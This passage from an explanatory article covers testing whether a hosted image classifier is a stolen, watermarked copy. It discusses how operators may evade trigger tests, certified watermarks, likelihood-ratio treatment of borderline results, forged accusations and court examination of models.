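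They also tested adding noise to every picture at the gateway. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 cut SEW's match rate from 100% to 15% and ordinary accuracy from 93% to 63%. They conclude that the method strikes a balance, because an operator has to damage the service to defeat the test. This is true at that noise level, as few customers would pay for 63% accuracy.

But the watermark fails before the service does. On average, SEW's stamp tolerates noise of 0.036 and ordinary pictures tolerate 0.065, a gap that helps the operator. In the noise test from *BELT*, a less specific stamp still worked 90.5% of the time at 0.05. An operator might also recover accuracy by fine-tuning the model on noisy pictures, as Guo, Zhang and colleagues did with distorted pictures, but the SEW experiment doesn't cover this. A match rate of 15% would be of little use to the owner, because all the triggers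 share one label and an unmarked ten-class model might give that label to 15% of noisy pictures anyway.

Specificity and tolerance conflict directly only when they concern the same kind of change. Someone searching for an imitation stamp can try any combination of pixel values, while a gateway that blurs or compresses pictures can change them in only a few ways. An owner could therefore give noisy stamps their correct labels, as SEW does, and give blurred, compressed or relit stamps the preset label, as ComMark does for its own triggers. Tests of gradient shaping offer some support for this, since the narrower triggers survived strong JPEG compression about as well as the plain ones.

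An owner could also embed two trigger sets, one specific and one tolerant, since a thief can't easily defeat both with the same attack. Two sets would give two chances of a false match, so each would need half the false-alarm rate to keep the overall rate the same.

The only alteration SEW's designers tested at the gateway was noise. Their other attacks change the model itself. They left out attacks that train a new model on the stolen model's answers because they consider these too expensive to be a likely threat to openly published models.

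### What a certificate for the weights covers

The evidence for all these methods comes from tests against particular attacks, and a new attack may do better. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Random noise is added to the model's weights while it learns the triggers. To check for the watermark, the owner makes many copies of the suspect model, adds fresh noise with standard deviation σ to each copy's weights, and takes the median of the copies' match rates.

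The guarantee applies to any change in the weights with a Euclidean length below ε:

median match rate after the change ≥ the p-quantile of match rates before it, where p = Φ(−ε/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε and σ are both 1, p is about 16%, so the owner finds the match rate that 84% of the noisy copies of the original model reach. The median match rate for the changed model can't be lower than that. For stamped text on CIFAR-10, the guaranteed rate was 100% for changes of length 0.6, 51% for length 1 and 5% for length 1.2. Ordinary accuracy fell from 89.3% to 86.0%, and watermarking roughly doubled the computation.

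The match rate depends on both the trigger images X and the weights θ, and the theorem assumes that X stays the same. A gateway replaces X with A(X) and leaves θ unchanged. The model would still recognise the original triggers, so the guarantee holds, but it doesn't help the owner because the model never receives those triggers.

It may seem possible to treat a change in the picture as a change in the weights. If the first layer multiplies a picture x by a matrix W, adding δ to the picture has the same effect as adding this to the matrix:

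(Wδ)xᵀ / ‖x‖²

However, the result depends on x. If a gateway alters 100 triggers in 100 different ways, each needs its own change to W, but the theorem covers only one change that applies to all of them. Most image classifiers also reuse a small set of weights across the whole picture, so many alterations to the image have no equivalent change in the weights.

Randomised smoothing was first used to certify a classifier's answers on altered pictures. The classifier adds noise to a picture many times and returns the most common label, and a theorem gives a size below which no change to the picture can affect the result. The operator of a stolen service has no reason to do this. The owner could imitate it by sending many noisy copies of each trigger and counting the answers. However, the theorem requires the same small change each time, and the gateway can alter every copy differently. Blur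 and relighting can also change a picture much more than such certificates cover.

The certified distances are short even for changes to the weights. One pass of gentle fine-tuning moved the weights of Bansal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model by 2.85, well beyond the certified range. After 50 passes, the match rate in an ordinary trigger test was only 9%, compared with 17% for a watermark learned without noisy weights. Training with noisy weights did help when the attacker fine-tuned on the model's own predicted labels. In that case 81% of triggers still worked, compared with 30% without the noise.

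The check with noisy weights still gave 100% after the same 50 passes of gentle fine-tuning, so an owner who obtained the model file could find a watermark that a label-only test had missed. The owner would first have to run the check on unmarked models, because all the stamped triggers share one label and strong noise in the weights might push any model towards a single label.

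## What to conclude from a failed or borderline test

A low match rate may mean that the service runs an independent model, or that it runs a stolen copy whose operator has removed the watermark, altered the incoming images or given false answers to suspicious queries. The match rate alone can't distinguish these cases, but the service would answer other queries differently in each, so the tester should plan those queries before sending the first trigger.

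| Explanation | Ordinary accuracy | Same image sent twice | Triggers of different types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent model | Could be anything | Same answer | All near the rates for unmarked models |
| Copy, watermark removed | Usually a little below the original's | Same answer | Some types often survive |
| Copy, altered images | Often clearly below the original's | Same answer, unless the alteration is random | Unrelated images and fine patterns tend to fail first |
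| Copy, selective answers | Almost unchanged | Answers to triggers may change | Odd-looking triggers fail more than ordinary-looking ones |

An owner who embedded several types of trigger can compare how each type does. These are match rates on CIFAR-10 after three kinds of interference:

| Trigger | Fine-tuned copy | New model trained on the copy's answers | Copy behind distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
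| Stamped text | 25% | 2% | 11% |
| Unrelated image | 99% | 95% | 6% |
| Perturbed image | 24% | 8% | 43% |

The first two columns come from Lee and colleagues, and the third from Guo, Zhang and colleagues' distortion attack without its fine-tuning stage. Removal is the likelier explanation if unrelated images still work and stamps don't, while the gateway is likelier if unrelated images fail almost completely. This is only a hint, because the two groups used different networks and trigger images, and an adaptive attacker can erase the difference. When Lee and colleagues' attacker knew the scheme, the 95% fell to 9%. Simple pruning is unlikely to explain any low match rate, since nine of their eleven schemes kept at least 99% of their triggers on CIFAR-10 after pruning.

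A copy trained only on the stolen model's answers can look just like an independent model in a watermark test. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, the researchers trained such copies for four tasks, including copies of conventional neural networks. One copy, trained only on the marked network's answers to ordinary pictures, agreed with that network on 98.5% of MNIST digits but matched only 5 of 50 triggers, the number expected by chance.

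### Control queries

The tester should mix ordinary images with the triggers in every session, in random order, and know in advance how the owner's model labels them. Hosted models can change without anyone trying to hide a theft, and *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) treats this problem separately from ownership testing. A routine update could explain the results if the answers to both change at the same time, but selective answering becomes more likely if only the answers to the triggers change.

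Sending the same image twice can expose a gateway that answers at random. With ten classes, two random answers agree 10% of the time, so about ten of 100 flagged images will get the same label twice. A model with no random step would label each image the same way both times. The operator can avoid detection by storing the first answer and reusing it. The tester can then change a few pixel values by one step, which almost never alters a classifier's label but may make the gateway draw a new answer.

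Stable answers don't rule out interference, though, because a gateway can treat near-identical images as one. Liu and colleagues explain that DAWN, the service that deliberately gives a few wrong answers, does this with a function that maps an image and a slightly perturbed copy to the same value. Unstable answers can also have an innocent cause, since some services crop images at random before classifying them. If random cropping is the cause, the labels of ordinary images near a decision boundary should also change.

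Decoys are images of the same type as the triggers, but the owner never trained the model on them. An owner could generate 200 abstract images, choose 100 at random as triggers and keep the rest as decoys. The decoys show how the service treats such images without using up any triggers. Networks often put strange images in one or two classes, as Choi and colleagues' network did with random noise, so if the decoys' labels are spread evenly over all ten classes, the gateway may be returning random labels. The owner should first check how unmarked networks label the same decoys, because some may spread them widely too.

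The natural control for a stamped trigger is the same photograph without the stamp. *ArmSSL* (2026) uses such pairs to test classifiers built on a stolen general-purpose image model, with a paired t-test to check whether the service's probabilities differ consistently within pairs. A tester who sees only labels can count how often the stamp changes the predicted label to the preset one, then repeat the count with 19 random decoy stamps. If the owner chose the real stamp at random and committed to it, it would have the highest count on an independent model only one time in 20.

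The tester should also divide the triggers at random between several days and accounts. If the match rate then differs greatly between accounts, the operator may be treating one of them differently. A fall over time could mean that the operator has recognised the triggers, but an update could also cause it. Some services forbid multiple accounts, so the tester may need permission or legal advice.

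Innocent preprocessing can produce nearly every sign that an operator has altered images to evade the test. Before the test, the owner should run the marked model on trigger images that have been resized and compressed in ordinary ways, and record the match rate for each trigger type. A drop in the match rate like the one that mild JPEG compression caused in Zhu and colleagues' stamp tests is not evidence of bad faith. A large loss of accuracy on ordinary images is more suspicious, because an honest operator has little reason to accept one.

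Faulty hardware can also make a test fail. In the study of hyperdimensional classifiers, researchers ran one on a chip with too little voltage and too fast a clock. Accuracy fell by up to 22 points, but an average of 25 to 41 of the 50 triggers still matched, depending on the task. The test failed only when the faults had ruined the classifier or made it hang.

### A borderline result, worked through

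Suppose a service has ten classes, and an owner tests it with 100 triggers whose random labels they committed to in advance. The pass mark is 21 matches, which keeps the false-alarm rate below 0.1%, and the service scores 17. An independent model would score 17 or more in about 2% of tests, so this result is unusual but not strong enough to justify an accusation.

A model that really was copied can still score low on the owner's watermark test. Lee and colleagues trained a new CIFAR-10 model on a watermarked model's outputs, then added a thief's own triggers. The new model gave the assigned label for 17% of the owner's abstract trigger images and 98% of the thief's triggers.

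The tester can compare how probable 17 matches would be under different explanations. If each trigger has probability q of matching, the likelihood ratio between a copy and an independent model is:

P(17 matches | copy) / P(17 matches | independent) = (q / 0.1)¹⁷ · ((1 − q) / 0.9)⁸³

To estimate q, the owner alters the triggers before the test and runs them on their own marked model. Suppose a light alteration leaves half of them working, a moderate one leaves 20%, and a heavy one leaves 10%, the same as chance:

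| Explanation | q | Probability of exactly 17 matches | Ratio to an independent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent model | 10% | 1.1% | 1 |
| Copy, light alteration | 50% | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Copy, moderate alteration | 20% | 7.9% | 7.4 |
| Copy, heavy alteration | 10% | 1.1% | 1 |

The result practically rules out a copy behind the light alteration and favours one behind the moderate alteration. It can't distinguish a copy behind the heavy alteration from an independent model. If a thief is equally likely to use any of the three, the average likelihood ratio is 2.8. This would raise a 50% prior probability of copying to about 74%, and a 10% prior to about 24%. The result is therefore weak evidence that the service runs a copy, even though the service failed the test.

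The tester has to choose the alterations before seeing the score. Someone who picks q afterwards can choose the value that best fits the score, here 17%, which gives a ratio of about 10. No score could then count as evidence for independence, because setting q to 10% always gives a ratio of 1.

Which triggers matched also matters. Suppose the owner had ranked the triggers by how well they survived alteration, and 14 of the 17 matches were in the sturdier half. If matches fell at random, that would happen only about once in 300 tests. But if an abstract image with the preset label "frog" looks vaguely like a frog, it may be both sturdier and more likely to get that label from an independent model. The owner should therefore check whether unmarked models show the same pattern.

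A second batch of triggers can settle a borderline case if the owner set the rule for using it in advance. Without such a rule, an owner could keep sending batches until one happened to pass. Suppose a service passes with at least 21 matches out of the first 100 triggers or at least 36 out of 200. A service with 17 matches in the first batch and 19 in the second would then pass. An independent model reaches 36 out of 200 about once in 2,600 tests, and the false-alarm rate for the whole procedure is at most 0.12%. A copy that matches 20% of triggers would pass on the first batch only 44% of the time, but would reach 36 out of 200 about 80% of the time.

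### Why failing doesn't prove innocence

A strict pass mark protects independent developers from false alarms, but it doesn't make a failure good evidence that a model is independent. By Bayes' rule:

odds of a copy after a failed test = odds before × P(fail | copy) / P(fail | independent)

With a pass mark of 21, an independent model fails 99.9% of the time, so the weight of a failure as evidence depends almost entirely on how often copies fail. If thieves never interfered with the test, a copy would almost always pass, and a failure would practically clear the service. If half of all thieves can reduce the match rate to chance, a failure lowers a 50% probability of copying only to 33%. If nine in ten can, it falls only to 47%.

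*Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), which describes a watermark for networks that process graphs, states that a failed test "does not establish absence of ownership". It adds that a pass alone proves neither copying nor legal title. The operator might have a licence, for example, or the accuser might have searched for convenient triggers after inspecting the suspect model.

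### False accusations

Liu and colleagues needed little computation to forge triggers that matched on nearly every independent CIFAR-10 model they tried. Training ten helper models took about three hours on one graphics processor, and computing the trigger images took another 14 minutes. An accuser whose own model had 75% accuracy could still make a false claim against a model with 86% accuracy.

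An innocent developer can train a model to resist adversarial perturbations, but a forged watermark may still pass the ownership test. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, this training reduced the forged match rate from 94.3% to 32.5% and lowered accuracy by about three points. The reduced match rate was still above 29%, the middle of the three pass marks they calculated for Adi and colleagues' scheme.

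Random labels don't prevent this forgery if the accuser sees them before choosing the images, because the accuser can compute an image to suit each label. An owner could avoid this suspicion by committing to the images first and having a public random number, published later, determine the labels. The owner would also have to disclose every set they had registered. Otherwise they could register many and present only the one whose labels the suspect model happened to match best.

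An accused developer also needs proof of when its model first existed. According to Liu and colleagues, none of the models in use when they wrote had a timestamped commitment. Without one, an accuser can query a model and compute triggers that fool it alone. Judges usually check for forgery by running the triggers on independent models, but that check would miss these triggers because the independent models wouldn't match. A developer can reduce this risk by registering a hash of each model before release.

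A tester whose triggers have failed may be tempted to compare the two models' answers on other pictures instead. This is called fingerprinting, and it needs no watermark, but it can also produce false claims. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, reversed the usual adversarial perturbation:

x̄ = x − γ · sign(∇J(x, y))

Changing a picture to lower the loss for its correct label makes it easier to classify. Independent models then give it the same label with similar confidence, which looks like copying. On a set of dog photographs, this reduced the distance that one method measured between independent models from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for models derived from the original. Agreement on the easy control images in an ownership test is therefore very poor evidence of copying. To prevent this mistake, a tester can compute test images that make the original model's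 outputs encode a signature chosen in advance. No false alarms were reported with this method.

A model with a genuine watermark may also contain another one. In the study of hyperdimensional classifiers, an attacker trained a second trigger set into watermarked conventional networks. The owner still matched on 49 to 50 of 50 triggers and the attacker on 19 to 32, so both passed. The researchers rely on timestamps to decide between such claims.

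### Examining the model itself

Every test gives the operator a chance to learn the triggers and disable them. Sano, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership Verification of DNN Models Using White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, note that the operator can see every query and block or manipulate the answers. In their work on ZeroMark, Guo and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming that verification happens once and in private. Repeated and slightly varied queries are especially easy to spot in a log, so the tester should use decoys for most of these queries and keep some triggers unused.

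The owner should stop testing and seek a neutral examiner if the planned batches end in a near miss, if the decoys get random-looking answers, or if there is other evidence of theft, such as a leaked file. According to *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), secrecy helps the owner resist evasion, but in a public dispute an outsider must be able to repeat the test without exposing secrets the owner could reuse. An examiner who receives the model file and keeps the triggers confidential can meet both needs.

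*GENIE* (2024), another watermark for graph networks, sets out a procedure for this. A judge puts a hash of the trigger set on a timestamped public record before the owner trains the model. In a dispute, the accused sends their model to the judge, who checks the hash, calculates the pass mark and runs the test. If there is no matching record, the owner loses. However, Lee and colleagues expect a thief to withhold the model unless the case goes to litigation.

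The examiner first has to check that the file contains the model behind the service. They can run the ordinary images from earlier tests through the model in the file and compare its answers with the recorded ones. If many differ, the operator may have updated the service or handed over another model, or the gateway may be changing the images. The examiner should also ask for the gateway's code and past versions of the model. If the triggers produce the watermark labels on the file but not through the service, the gateway is responsible, although its code may show only ordinary resizing. If they fail on both, the model may be independent, or someone may have stolen it and removed the watermark.

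Comparing the weights can help in that last case. A lightly fine-tuned copy usually keeps weights close to the original's, while separately trained networks start from different random values. A new model trained on the original's answers also starts from scratch, so this comparison can miss it. Some owners put a second watermark directly in the weights. Liu and colleagues warn that retraining easily removes the older designs. *NeuralMark*, the method in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025), is designed to resist attempts to forge or overwrite the mark. In *CHIP* (2025), an authority replaces one kind of layer in the suspect model with a secret version from the plaintiff and checks, among other things, that the model still classifies ordinary images accurately.

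If the operator won't hand over the file, the examiner can set the owner a challenge. In Sano and colleagues' method, the examiner picks a picture, a class and a probability, such as 30% for "truck". The owner uses the gradients of their own model to alter the picture until that model gives the requested probability, while the correct class stays on top. The examiner then sends the picture to the service and calculates:

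error = |requested probability − returned probability| / requested probability

If the service returns 29.7%, the error is 1%. In tests on ImageNet with 100 pictures for each pair of networks, the average error was close to zero for identical models and close to 100% for different ones. The examiner can set as many new challenges as needed, so the test doesn't depend on a fixed trigger set that could be used up. The altered pictures look normal and keep their usual labels.

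However, the method needs exact probabilities and was tested only on identical copies, so it might fail if the model is fine-tuned or a gateway compresses the images. An accuser with enough access to the service could also adjust a picture by trial and error, so the examiner should allow little time between setting the challenge and testing the result.

No published court or arbitration decision seems to have relied on a trigger test, and Shao, Zhu and colleagues note that the law has no mature provisions for a neutral verifier. The closest case concerned a model that turns photographs into comic-style pictures. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that on 31 March 2025 the court upheld a ruling that Yiruike, the company behind the B612 camera app, had violated the competitive interest of Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. The court protected Douyin's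 model under unfair-competition law but not copyright. Douyin had argued that the two models had highly similar architecture and parameters, and National Law Review says the court ruled after comparing the models themselves.
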